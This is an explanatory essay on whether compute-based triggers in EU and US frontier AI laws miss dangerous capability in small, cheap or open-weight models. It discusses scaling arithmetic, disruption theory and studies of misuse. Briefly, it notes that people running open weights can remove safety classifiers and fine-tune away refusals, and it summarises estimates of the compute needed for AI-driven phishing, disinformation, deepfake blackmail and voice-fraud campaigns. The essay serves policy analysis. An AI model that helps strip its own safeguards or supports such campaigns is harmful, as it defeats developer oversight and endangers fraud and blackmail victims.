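# Do frontier AI rules miss dangerous capability in cheap and open-weight models?

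## How frontier AI rules decide which models they cover

Frontier AI rules are laws that place safety duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. They typically require developers to test models for dangerous abilities, publish a plan for handling the risks, and report serious incidents. Such duties have applied in the European Union since August 2025 and in California since January 2026. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a survey of the state laws by the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank. Several bills are before Congress.

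These laws apply their heaviest duties only to some models. *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (Center for Data Innovation, 2026) treats the models lawmakers want to reach as a narrow class, the few very capable ones that might help kill large numbers of people or cause a billion dollars in harm. Developers have to know whether a law applies before anyone has established how dangerous their model is, so a law cannot simply cover "dangerous models". Each law therefore has a trigger, a test that brings a model or company under the rule. The most common trigger is a compute threshold, which is met when the amount of computation used to train a model passes a fixed number.

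### Training compute

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, which training adjusts until the model predicts text well. The text arrives in tokens, pieces somewhat shorter than an average English word. For each token the computer runs a forward pass through the parameters to produce a prediction, then a backward pass to work out how each parameter contributed to the error. The forward pass takes about two operations per parameter (one multiplication, one addition) and the backward pass about four. That gives a rule of thumb:

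C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here C is the training compute in FLOP (floating-point operations, the arithmetic operations a chip performs), P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), which explain how the EU's executive interprets the EU's AI law, give developers this formula as one way to estimate their training compute.

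Estimated as 6 × parameters × training tokens, training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 9 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the EU threshold of 10^25. Training the same model on 17 trillion tokens would take 1.02 × 10^25 FLOP, just over the threshold.

Many recent models use a mixture-of-experts design, which routes each token through only a few of many sub-networks. For these models, P has to mean the active parameters, the ones that do arithmetic on a given token. A model with a trillion parameters, 40 billion of them active, takes 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP to train on the same 15 trillion tokens. It has ten times as many parameters as the first model but takes well under half the compute.

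Developers can also estimate training compute by multiplying the number of chips, the running time in seconds, the peak speed of a chip and the share of that speed the run achieved. In one example, the European Commission assumes that Nvidia's H100 chip has a peak speed of 989 trillion operations a second and that the run achieves half of it. At that rate, 10^25 FLOP takes about 5.6 million chip-hours, or a little over three weeks on 10,000 chips. In an earlier Q&A, the Commission estimated the cost of training at this level in the tens of millions of euros. Under the guidelines, an estimate need only be accurate to within 30 per cent, so when a developer reports 9 × 10^24 FLOP, the true figure could be anywhere from 6.3 to 11.7 × 10^24, on either side of the 10^25 threshold.

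The formula covers one training run, but the legal total also includes other compute. Under Recital 111 of the EU's AI Act, part of the explanatory preamble, the total includes compute used for anything meant to improve the model before deployment, such as fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of data) and generating synthetic training data. Under the Commission's guidelines, if a developer generates 100 samples of private training data and keeps the best ten, the compute used for all 100 counts. The guidelines exclude compute used for safety testing and for failed experiments that staff learned from but that contributed nothing directly to the model.

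When a developer makes a cheap model by distillation, training it on the outputs of a stronger one, the guidelines don't count the compute used to train the stronger model. A company that distils from a rival's model therefore has to count only the compute it used for its own training and for generating any private data, even though training the rival's model took much more. The rule is less clear when one company develops both models, because the Commission treats whatever a provider develops downstream of one large training run as the same model.

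### The European Union

The AI Act has two tiers for general-purpose models. The lower tier starts at around 10^23 FLOP for models that generate language, or that turn text into images or video. This threshold comes from the guidelines rather than the Act and is only indicative. A model below it can still qualify if it is unusually versatile, and a speech-transcription model above it can fall outside the tier. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, providers in this tier must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. These are transparency duties. Safety duties apply only in the upper tier, which covers models with "systemic risk". Providers of those models must also carry out adversarial tests (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave), assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and secure the model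 against theft.

Under Article 51 of the Act, a model can enter the upper tier in two ways. The first is by having "high impact capabilities", which the law presumes once the model's training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The second is by designation. The Commission can designate a model, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel, if the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to high impact capabilities. The article also requires the Commission to amend the compute threshold when technical progress makes that necessary, but the threshold has not changed since the Act came into force in 2024. It is still 10^25 FLOP in the Commission's consolidated text of 27 July 2026, which includes that year's amendments.

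Under Article 52, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will cross it, which can be before training starts. With the notice, it may argue that its model, exceptionally, presents no systemic risk. Under the guidelines, the provider bears the burden of proof and cannot use safeguards to get a model out of the category, because the category exists to require them.

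High-impact capabilities are defined as those that "match or exceed" the capabilities of the most advanced models, and the guidelines make clear that this level moves with the frontier. There is no reason to expect the same of a danger level, meaning the capability at which a model gives serious help towards a particular large harm. A model could have passed the danger level for a certain kind of cyberattack and still be a year behind the best systems. If it took more than 10^25 FLOP to train, the presumption still covers it, though its provider could argue for release from the category because the model is behind the frontier. If it took less, the first route into the upper tier is hard to apply to it.

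The Act also lets the European Commission designate models below the compute threshold, and on paper this power is broad. The criteria in Annex XIII include the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, the compute used (or cost, time or energy as a proxy) and the kinds of input and output. Recital 111 adds the number of business and end users, the model's autonomy and the tools it can use. In its guidance on AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, the Commission notes that autonomy or tool use can be decisive. But until the Commission adopts its own benchmarks, providers have to notify it only when a model crosses a compute threshold, according to a footnote in the guidelines. A model below that threshold can be designated only if someone at the Commission or on the scientific panel notices it.

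Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify, can get a partial exemption. If the licence is free and open-source, and the provider publishes information on the model's architecture and how to use it, the provider need not keep technical documentation for the authorities or for companies that build on the model. It must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. A licence that forbids commercial use, or requires a separate agreement above a certain number of users, disqualifies the model, so many models that people loosely call "open source" would not be exempt. The exemption does not apply to the upper tier, so an open-weight model with systemic risk carries the same duties as a closed one.

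A company that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of a new model only if the change is significant. The Commission's indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. If the company cannot find out or estimate that figure, the test becomes a third of the relevant legal threshold, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a systemic-risk model. Fine-tuning the 100-billion-parameter model from the example above on 100 million tokens takes about 6 × 10^19 FLOP, some 50,000 times less than a third of its training compute. The guidelines acknowledge that few modifications now meet the test and call it "primarily forward-looking".

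This gap is smaller than it looks for a model in the upper tier, because the original provider must assess the model's risks throughout its life, and modest fine-tuning by others is a foreseeable use. But someone can fine-tune a model below the 10^25 threshold for a harmful purpose at trivial cost, and neither that person nor the original developer has a duty under these provisions to test the result, unless the Commission designates the model.

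The Commission could not enforce these rules in their first year because its powers began only on 2 August 2026. Those powers include evaluating models, restricting their access to the market and fining providers up to 3 per cent of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

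### The United States

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) sets a compute threshold ten times higher than Europe's. It defines a frontier model as one that is trained on broad data, general in its output, adaptable to many tasks, and trained with more than 10^26 operations, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025). The bill-tracking service PolicyRisk notes that fine-tuning counts towards the total. Anyone who has trained such a model, or started to, is a "frontier developer" and must, among other things, publish a transparency report with each new frontier model, according to the law firm ZwillGen.

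A frontier developer counts as "large" if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* notes that most of the law's duties apply only to large developers, including the duty to write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. Because a company must meet both the compute and revenue tests to have these heavier duties, a very rich firm has no duties under SB 53 if its biggest model took 9 × 10^25 FLOP to train. A start-up without revenue that trains a model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP has only the lighter duties. The law defines catastrophic risk in terms of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident, but it uses this definition to set what developers must plan for, not to decide which models are covered.

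SB 53 makes no exception for open-weight models, and no official can extend it to models below its compute threshold, which remains 10^26 operations. According to a California Assembly committee analysis, amendments excluded models below the threshold and removed the Attorney General's power to adjust by regulation which developers the law covers. Instead, the state's Department of Technology reports each year on whether the definitions still fit, with the first assessment due by 1 January 2027. Only the Legislature can act on the department's advice.

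New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. That version covered models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP at a compute cost above $100 million. It also covered models distilled from a frontier model if their own compute cost exceeded $5 million, a rare attempt to regulate cheaper models that inherit frontier capability. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it to resemble California's law. The amended Act keeps the 10^26 FLOP threshold but replaces the compute-cost test with a requirement that the developer have annual revenue above $500 million. It takes effect on 1 January 2027.

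There is no federal statute of this kind, but President Biden's executive order of October 2023 created a federal reporting rule, which lasted until President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The order defined the models it addressed partly by size ("at least tens of billions of parameters") and partly by dangerous performance. Until officials could work out something better, it required companies to report on any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA or proteins, the threshold was 10^23, a thousand times lower, evidently because the drafters thought a specialised model could become dangerous on far less compute than a general one. Neither the EU nor California has a separate threshold for biological models.

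*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), an article in the newsletter Transformer, compares three bills now before Congress that would go well beyond reporting. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model, the SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies, and the FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. The article compares the bills' powers but gives no compute or revenue threshold for any of them. The closest it comes to describing a trigger is a SAFE AI Act clause that would let the regulator limit "inputs to the development of frontier models", most obviously compute.

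Earlier drafts are more specific. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reported that the first version of the FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026, set requirements that varied with the size of the developer. That bill grew out of a longer draft, the Great American AI Act, which according to ArcaMax used California's $500 million revenue threshold for its heavier duties. Another draft, which circulated in October, would have set the compute threshold at 10^25. In a post reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, attributed that draft to Anthropic and objected that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". The compute threshold that a federal law would most likely use is therefore still uncertain by at least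 a factor of ten.

### Small, cheap and open

Having few parameters, being cheap to train, being cheap to use and having open weights are four different properties, and a model can have any one of them without the others. People who worry about what these thresholds miss tend to use "small", "cheap" and "open" interchangeably.

The number of parameters mostly determines how much memory a model needs, and so whether it runs on a laptop or only in a data centre. It is a poor guide to training compute, because a developer can train a small model on a great deal of text. The Commission's own examples include a model with 600 million parameters whose training took 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP and another with 3.8 billion that took 7.5 × 10^22. The smaller one, at less than a sixth of the size, used nearly twice the compute, since its developer trained it on 36 trillion tokens against 3.3 trillion. The same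 thing can happen near the upper threshold, as three invented models show:

| Total parameters | Active parameters | Training tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | Above 10^25? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 trillion | 40 billion | 15 trillion | 3.6 × 10^24 | No |
| 100 billion | 100 billion | 15 trillion | 9 × 10^24 | No |
| 50 billion | 50 billion | 40 trillion | 1.2 × 10^25 | Yes |

The smallest of the three is the only one over the EU line.

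Low training cost is the property closest to what a compute threshold measures, but the match is loose. The law counts operations, regardless of their cost. As chips improve, 10^25 FLOP costs less, so developers with less money can reach a fixed threshold. A headline figure for the cost of a training run, however, usually leaves out salaries, data and failed experiments. Capability per FLOP also rises as methods and data improve, a trend known as algorithmic efficiency, so a model just under the threshold in 2026 can do more than one just under it in 2024.

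A count of training compute doesn't measure how much a model costs to use. Answering a question takes roughly two operations per active parameter for each token the model reads or writes, so the 50-billion-parameter model in the table needs about half as much computing per token as the 100-billion one. It is cheaper to use because its developer spent more on training it. What the customer pays also depends on how many tokens the model uses for an answer, how efficiently the company runs its chips, and how much money it will lose to win business. Low prices still matter for oversight because they let more people run a capable model thousands of times, for good or harmful purposes.

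Releasing a model openly does not change how much compute was used to train it. A closed model's parameters, or weights, stay on servers that the developer controls. Users send in requests, and the developer can refuse some of them, keep records, close an account or withdraw the model. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the parameters. Anyone with suitable hardware can then run the model privately and fine-tune it, including to remove its tendency to refuse harmful requests, and the developer can neither monitor nor recall those copies. A fully open-source release would also include the training data and code. Open-weight models can be large. The trillion-parameter model in the table would be open-weight if its developer posted its parameters online, although few people own the machines to run it.

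A compute threshold thus measures only one of the four properties directly, and does so imperfectly. A small model that is cheap to run and free to download can still be covered if its developer trained it long enough, while a model that is very large or has nearly frontier-level capability may not be. How serious this fault is depends on whether dangerous capability builds up in cheaper and open-weight models that rules based on large training runs miss. Some critics say it does, because cheap models improve below the threshold until they are dangerous, much as cheap products have improved and displaced the leading firms in other industries. Defenders of the present approach reply that dangerous capability appears first in the largest models, so watching those gives governments warning before cheaper ones catch up. Others accept that some models need closer oversight but want to identify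 them by something other than compute, such as what a model can do, how people use it or how large its developer is.

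## The case that danger builds up below the threshold

In the 1990s, Clayton Christensen of Harvard Business School drew on the history of the disk-drive industry to develop the idea that a cheap, inferior product can improve until it displaces the leaders. People now use "disruption" for almost any upheaval in business. In *Disruptive Innovation*, Christensen, McDonald and colleagues (2018) object that this loose use hides a narrower claim about why competent firms lose to products worse than their own.

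### How a worse product wins

Christensen sorts innovations by what they do for a firm's existing customers. A sustaining innovation improves a product in ways those customers already value. A disruptive innovation is worse by the same measures, at least at first, but it is cheaper, smaller, simpler or more convenient, which attracts buyers the leading firms care little about. The distinction doesn't depend on how advanced the technology is. Coating disks with thin metal films took each of the pioneers more than eight years and $50 million, yet it was a sustaining innovation, and established firms led it, as they led every other sustaining change in the disk-drive industry. The disruptive changes were mostly easy to engineer because they combined off-the-shelf parts in new, simpler designs.

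A disruptive product first needs a foothold, a group of buyers who will accept its faults. In low-end disruption, these are the least demanding customers in an existing market. Minimills, which make steel from scrap in small plants, started with cheap products such as reinforcing bar and moved up to more expensive ones. By the mid-1990s they had 40 per cent of the North American market, and no traditional steel company had built a plant using their technology. Christensen later distinguished this from new-market disruption, in which the first buyers had never bought that kind of product before, as with early personal computers.

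Engineers usually improve a product faster than customers' needs grow, so the leading product comes to offer more than most buyers can use. This overshoot lets the entrant expand beyond its foothold, because its cheaper product is improving too. Once that product is good enough for mainstream buyers, they have little reason to pay for the better one, and they choose on reliability, convenience or price.

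Leading firms often see the entrant coming but have good reasons to leave it alone. The cheap product earns lower margins, their best customers don't want it, and its market is too small to matter to a large company. To grow by 20 per cent, a firm with $40 million in sales needs another $8 million, which a new market might supply. A firm with $4 billion needs another $800 million. By the time the market is big enough to interest the large firm, the entrant has a lead of several years.

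Christensen built this account from case studies. Researchers have published few statistical tests of it, and those covered in MIT Sloan Management Review's *How Useful Is the Theory of Disruptive Innovation?* suggest that full disruptions are rare.

### Disk drives in 1981

Christensen's best-known case is the arrival of the 5.25-inch disk drive. In 1981 the standard drive for minicomputers, the mid-sized business machines of the time, used 8-inch disks. His figures for a typical drive of each kind in that year are:

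| | 8-inch drive | 5.25-inch drive |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity | 60 megabytes | 10 megabytes |
| Price of one drive | $3,000 | $2,000 |
| Price per megabyte | $50 | $200 |

Minicomputer makers wanted 40 to 60 megabytes per machine, and the new drive offered a sixth of the capacity at four times the price per megabyte. It was also slower. But makers of desktop personal computers needed something small and light that cost $2,000 rather than $3,000, and 10 megabytes was plenty. The 8-inch drive had entered the market in much the same way. According to the Computer History Museum's *1979: Hard disk diameter shrinks to eight inches*, minicomputer users liked its size and low power needs even though each megabyte at first cost more than on the older 14-inch drives.

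Christensen, in *The Rigid Disk Drive Industry* (1993), compared the disk capacity that computer buyers wanted with the capacity that drive makers supplied. He measured demand by the capacity that came with the median-priced computer of each type every year, and supply by the average capacity of all new drives of each size. The capacity that desktop buyers wanted grew by about 25 per cent a year, while the capacity of new 5.25-inch drives grew by about 50 per cent. The small drives therefore came to exceed what desktop buyers wanted, and they moved into minicomputers and then mainframes. By 1985 only half of the firms making 8-inch drives had introduced a 5.25-inch model, and the other half never did.

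Christensen found no statistically significant difference in how much performance established firms and entrants got out of the same components, so the losing firms were not worse at engineering. The established firms fell behind because they followed their own customers' advice. Seagate, for example, had pioneered the 5.25-inch drive. In early 1985 its engineers showed working prototypes of a smaller, 3.5-inch drive to the desktop-computer makers who bought its existing products. Those customers wanted 40 or 60 megabytes and the prototypes held 20, so Seagate's executives cancelled the project. The company began shipping 3.5-inch drives in 1988, after the industry had sold nearly $750 million worth of them.

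### The regulator in the incumbent's place

Comparing a regulator to one of Christensen's incumbent firms helps show what has to be true for the rules to fail. The comparison is an addition to the arguments against compute thresholds, which do not come from Christensen or depend on the analogy. *Small models, big threats* (Puri, 2026) never cites him. *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation* (Kembery, 2024), a Cambridge master's dissertation, takes its framework from the philosopher Thomas Kuhn and the economist Giovanni Dosi, whose idea of technological trajectories Christensen also used.

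In the analogy, the largest training runs correspond to the incumbent's best customers, because the law directs the regulator's attention to them and the most impressive new capability appears there. A model trained on less compute than the threshold corresponds to the small disk drive, and the level of capability at which a model becomes dangerous corresponds to the buyers' needs. Overshoot occurs when the best models can do far more than a given fraud or cyberattack requires, since a criminal can then manage with a much weaker one.

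A disk-drive maker ignored small drives because they would have earned it less, but a regulator has no profit margins to protect. If a regulator overlooks small models, that is because of how legislators wrote the rules. Below the threshold, California's officials have no power, and the European Commission can only designate models one by one.

The argument then has four premises:

1. Cheap entrants start below the compute threshold.
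2. Their models improve faster than the danger level rises.
3. The models reach the danger level while their training compute is still below the threshold.
4. Overseers do not look there in time.

If all four hold, some models will be able to give serious help in causing a large harm, and no one will have had a duty to test them for that ability.

The argument doesn't require cheap models to overtake the frontier, and this makes it easier to defend than a prediction that today's leading AI companies will lose their market. Suppose a product starts at one-sixth of the performance it needs and improves by 50 per cent a year, roughly as the 5.25-inch drive did. The time it takes to catch up is

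t = ln(6) ÷ ln(1.5 ÷ r)

where r is the factor by which the requirement grows each year. If the requirement grows by 25 per cent a year, catching up takes almost ten years. If it stays still, catching up takes about four and a half. If it grows by 50 per cent, the product never catches up at all. A cheap model chasing a frontier that improves as fast as it does is in this last position, but the same model chasing a fixed danger level gets there in under five years. Capability doesn't come in units like megabytes, so these numbers only illustrate the point. A danger level isn't strictly fixed either. It rises when defences improve, for instance when software companies repair the flaws that attackers use, and the second premise fails if defenders improve as fast as cheap models do.

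The third premise, that a cheap model can become dangerous before it crosses the compute threshold, is the most demanding. If the model crossed the threshold first, the rule would cover it. Which happens first depends on how quickly the compute needed for a given capability falls. Kembery cites an estimate by Ho and colleagues that it halves about every 8.4 months for language models, with a plausible range of 5.3 to 13 months. If a dangerous ability first appeared in a model trained with 10^26 FLOP, developers could reproduce it with 10^25 FLOP after about 28 months at that rate, or 18 to 43 months across the range. A fixed threshold, such as the EU's, which has not changed since 2024, therefore covers a given danger only temporarily.

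In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), machine-learning researcher Sara Hooker made a broader criticism. She argued that the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and changes quickly, so lawmakers who set a compute threshold overestimate how well anyone can predict which abilities appear at which scale. On this view, the 28-month figure in the example above is too precise, because nobody can say with confidence at what scale a dangerous ability will first appear, or whether it will depend on training compute at all.

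### Shrinking models

Puri, a researcher at the think tank RAND, offers the most direct evidence on the first two premises. He downloaded results for more than 5,000 models from a public leaderboard on Hugging Face, the main website where developers share open-weight models. The leaderboard gave every model the same six tests, covering following instructions, reasoning, mathematics, graduate-level science and general knowledge. Puri averaged the six results into one score, on which the best model reached 52 per cent. He then chose five score levels, from 30 to 50 per cent, and estimated how large a model had to be to beat each one at a given date. For this he used the size that a quarter of the qualifying models fell below, so that one unusually good small model could not set the trend.

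The model size needed to reach a given score fell steeply at every score level. For a score of 35 per cent it fell about tenfold in a year, though Puri writes "more than" tenfold in one place and "as much as" tenfold in another. The decline also appeared in each of the six tests taken separately. Among Meta's open-weight Llama models, he found that models of every size had improved and that their scores had converged at around 45 per cent. The year probably ended around May 2025, when he last consulted many of his sources, so the data are now about a year and a half old.

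He counts any model with fewer than 30 billion parameters as "low-compute". Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, by the usual estimate, so a developer would have to train a 30-billion-parameter model on about 56 trillion tokens to reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Training it on even 36 trillion tokens, a very large amount of text, would use only 6.5 × 10^24 FLOP. Nearly every model in this class therefore starts below the EU threshold and far below California's.

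The evidence that small models are improving is good, but Puri tracked parameters, while the law's threshold is based on training compute. Developers can train a small model on far more text, so a tenfold fall in size could go with a much smaller fall in training compute, or none. His measure also depends on which models people upload. If hobbyists post hundreds of variants of one good small model, the typical size of a qualifying model drops even though nobody has discovered anything new.

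Puri also acknowledges that a model can score well on tests without being useful. Many people in the field suspect developers of tuning their models to the tests. Puri had to infer each model's creation date from its file history, so if a developer improved a model without renaming it, he would have dated its abilities too early. His dates matched public announcements for three well-known model families, and he expects few such errors elsewhere.

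### Simulated harm campaigns

Reaching the danger level is a separate matter from improving, and here Puri turned to simulation. He took four kinds of abuse, based each on real events, and worked out how much computing a criminal would need to carry it out with small open-weight models:

| Campaign | Real case | What the models would have to produce |
|---|---|---|
| Targeted phishing e-mails | Fraud against the company Ubiquiti in 2015, which cost it over $46 million | 2,500 to 25,000 messages in 15 to 30 days |
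| Disinformation by fake accounts | 13,000 automated accounts that posted about the Brexit referendum | 50,000 to 100,000 posts in 15 to 30 days |
| Fake nude images for blackmail | The DeepNude app of 2019 | 75,000 to 150,000 images in 50 to 100 days |
| Phone fraud with a cloned voice | Voice scams reported in 2023 | A spoken reply within one or two seconds |

He ran popular open models for text, images and speech on an Nvidia V100, an older data-centre chip, and measured how much arithmetic and memory traffic each piece of output took. He multiplied these figures by the number of pieces to estimate the computing resources a campaign would need. Because the length of the messages and the size of model required are uncertain, he repeated the calculation many times with values drawn from plausible ranges. He then raised the upper estimates tenfold to allow for steps he had left out, such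 as researching a victim online, and lowered the lower estimates tenfold to allow for more efficient software.

A single V100, or one M2 Ultra, an Apple chip sold in desktop computers, had enough computing power for much of the estimated range in all four campaigns. Ten V100s, which Puri says anyone could buy on eBay for thousands of dollars, would exceed the highest estimate for every campaign. Export controls covered neither chip when he wrote.

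Puri's estimates suggest that if governments lowered their limits on computing power enough to stop such campaigns, they would also stop ordinary work. He estimated the computing needed for five ordinary jobs: recognising objects from a self-driving car, predicting protein structures, transcribing a call centre's conversations, screening a company's e-mail for phishing, and training a recommendation system. He reports that each job needs more computing than any of the harm campaigns.

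Puri's own inputs do not support such a clean result. The smallest disinformation campaign in his ranges has 50,000 posts of 50 tokens each, written by a model with 2 billion parameters. At two operations per parameter per token, that takes 10^16 operations. He puts a day of call-centre transcription at between 10^13 and 10^14 operations and a day of e-mail screening at between 10^14 and 10^15, both well below the campaign. The screening figure is also too low, because a thousand employees receiving 100 e-mails of 100 tokens each makes ten million tokens, not the 800,000 he uses. Correcting this raises screening to about 10^16 operations, the same as the smallest campaign. The two groups therefore overlap, as Puri says in his introduction, and this is enough to support his practical point that a limit on computing power cannot separate fraud from call-centre work.

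That point concerns the computing needed to run a model, however, while the laws in Europe and California count the computing used to train it. A government could lower a training threshold without affecting anyone who only runs models. The obstacle is that a lower threshold would cover many more developers, most of them harmless.

Puri concedes that nobody has fully proved that models under 30 billion parameters are good enough to carry out these campaigns. His simulation shows what a campaign would cost if they are. He relies on other people's experiments for evidence that they are. In one, language models with as few as 7 billion parameters wrote political messages more persuasive than a human control group's. In others, people could tell fake faces or voices from real ones only about 60 per cent of the time, and the programs that made the fakes were tiny. He also cites a study of a larger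 model, in which Claude 3.5, a closed commercial system, wrote phishing e-mails as persuasive as those of human experts. Puri infers that small models can do the same because several open ones have since overtaken it in a public ranking. He cites steep rises in fraud too, but notes that reports of such crimes rarely identify the model involved.

The four campaigns are also much less severe than the harms that frontier laws target. The Ubiquiti fraud cost less than a twentieth of the $1 billion at which damage counts as catastrophic under SB 53. Puri replies that a small amount of computing can still do great damage, for example by helping someone design a pathogen, but he did not simulate this. He accepts that limits on computing power would help against abuses whose severity depends on scale, such as mass surveillance or swarms of autonomous drones. His study makes a good case that models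 below the threshold can already help with serious crime. It also gives reason to worry that they may eventually help cause mass casualties, but little evidence that they can do so now.

### Routes away from large training runs

A developer can also escape attention without making the model small. In July 2024, Kembery gave an early and fairly complete account of how. He calls the prevailing view of AI "Big Compute" and grants that it has served regulators well. Large training runs are so expensive that regulators have few developers to watch. They can use the amount of compute to forecast what a model will be able to do before its training is finished. And chips are physical objects, so governments can count them and restrict their sale.

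His dissertation describes five developments that weaken these advantages. Small models need less compute to train and run. Developers can train hidden models without the authorities detecting it. With augmented models, people add abilities to an existing model instead of training a stronger one. Decentralised processes spread the work over many scattered machines, so there is no single large data centre to inspect. Open-weight models let people start with a model that is already trained. These developments reinforce one another. For example, someone can download an open-weight model and add tools to it using almost none of the compute that a threshold measures.

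Kembery cites a projection by the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, that the cost of training a model to any given level of capability would fall about a thousandfold in five years. By 2029, training a model as good as the best of 2024 would cost about as much as a family car, and training one like Microsoft's small Phi-3 would cost $83. These are extrapolations, and he warns that progress might hit an unknown ceiling. But even a much slower fall would bring training within reach of far more people. He also suggests that frontier models might speed up this fall in costs. If they become good at AI research, the companies that spend the most on compute could discover methods that reduce everyone else's need for it. He calls this a "slipstream effect".

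### Open weights and the time to react

The fourth premise, that overseers do not look below the threshold in time, is partly a claim about what powerful people pay attention to. *AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks of Open Models*, a forum post of February 2026, says that "The Adolescence of Technology", an essay on the dangers of AI by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, runs to nearly 20,000 words without mentioning open models. The post makes the same complaint about *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of how AI might develop, by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues.

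On this argument, the omission matters because most of the defences Amodei proposes depend on the developer keeping control of the model. Anthropic trains its models to refuse dangerous requests and runs separate programs, called classifiers, that detect and block answers about biological weapons. Someone running a model on their own machine can leave out the classifiers and train away the refusals. An open-weight model with the same abilities should follow within six to twelve months, according to the post, and Amodei's defences would do nothing about it even if every frontier company adopted them all.

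A regulator can order a company to withdraw a closed model after release, but nobody can recall published weights, so an overseer has to find the danger in an open-weight model before it is released. Rules that apply only after someone notices a problem are therefore least suited to open-weight models. This is true whatever the model's size or cost, but the developer of an open-weight model trained above the threshold will have had to test it before release.

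The post describes open models as a valuable public good and a check on the power of the largest AI companies, and it does not ask governments to regulate them now. Its warning is meant to give people time to look for alternatives to regulation.

In an exchange quoted in the post, Kokotajlo explained why he left open models out. He thought a minor lab might release an open-weight model in 2028 that matched the leading model of early 2027, though he was not confident. By then, he argued, governments and companies would have far more powerful systems, which would probably discover any terrorists using the open model to build a biological weapon. But according to the post, this would require surveillance of people who use open models all over the world, which no country could set up alone or quickly, and the first signs that AI can help with biological weapons have already appeared. Kokotajlo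 thus accepts that an open model may reach the danger level, and relies on whoever controls the strongest models to prevent the harm.

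## The case for watching the frontier first

Like most defenders of compute thresholds, Kokotajlo assumes in his reply that a dangerous ability appears first in the most expensive models and reaches cheaper or open-weight ones only after a lag. If that is right, a regulator who can watch only a few developers should watch the ones that spend the most.

### Compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler (2024) argue in *Training Compute Thresholds* that training compute is currently the best measure for identifying models that deserve a closer look. They start from scaling laws, which are patterns found in past training runs. As training compute grows, a model's loss (roughly, its average error in predicting text) falls predictably, and models with lower loss can usually do more.

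Compute also has practical advantages as a measure for regulators. A developer knows roughly how much compute a training run will take before it starts, so a regulator can require strong security during training, without waiting for a model to test. A developer that cuts compute to avoid the rules gets a weaker model unless it also improves its methods, whereas it might lower its score on a particular benchmark without weakening the model much. Cloud companies that rent out chips can also confirm how much compute a customer used without seeing its code or data.

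A compute threshold mostly spares small developers as well. Heim and Koessler estimate that, at an optimistic rental price for chips, the final training run costs about $7 million for 10^25 FLOP and $70 million for 10^26. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* bases its case mainly on this point. It argues that if governments dropped the threshold and tested every new model for dangerous abilities, the cost would put many start-ups out of business, and most of the tests would be on models nobody had reason to suspect. It proposes setting the threshold just above the current generation of models, testing the next generation, and raising the threshold if the tests find nothing.

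Heim and Koessler nevertheless call compute "a very crude proxy for risk". Compute predicts loss, loss predicts capability and capability predicts risk, but each prediction is imprecise. Larger models have done worse than smaller ones on some tasks, and some abilities seem to appear suddenly as loss gradually falls. Risk also depends on who wants to cause harm and how well society can defend itself. As a hypothetical example, if each of the three correlations were 0.8 and their errors were unrelated, the correlation between compute and risk would be 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.51. Compute would then account for only about a quarter of the variation in risk.

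This is why they want compute to serve only as a filter. A developer that crosses the threshold should have to notify the regulator, test the model and assess its risks, and the results should decide which safeguards the model needs. Other regulators work similarly. The US Environmental Protection Agency first checks whether a contaminant's concentration exceeds a set level, and carries out a full ecological assessment only if it does.

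Heim and Koessler can therefore accept much of Hooker's criticism that compute predicts risk badly, and they cite her on the point. The second stage, testing, will clear a harmless model that crosses the threshold, but it won't catch a dangerous one that stays below, because that model is never tested. Heim and Koessler concede that some low-compute models could pose significant risks, and expect other regulation to deal with part of the problem. How good the filter is depends on how often it misses a dangerous model, and we can't work that out from scaling laws alone.

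Their advice to count only the compute used in pre-training, the first and largest stage, is out of date. They gave it because fine-tuning usually added about 1 per cent to the compute, and 14 per cent in the largest case they knew of, apart from one small robotics model. Yet they also cited estimates that improvements made after pre-training can be worth a five- to twentyfold increase in compute. According to *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards, is now among the main sources of progress. The EU's broader count, which includes reinforcement learning, looks better.

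### The access effect and the performance effect

Falling costs might seem to undermine a policy of watching the biggest spenders. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain why they need not. They write a model's performance, p, as

p = f_a(f_h(i))

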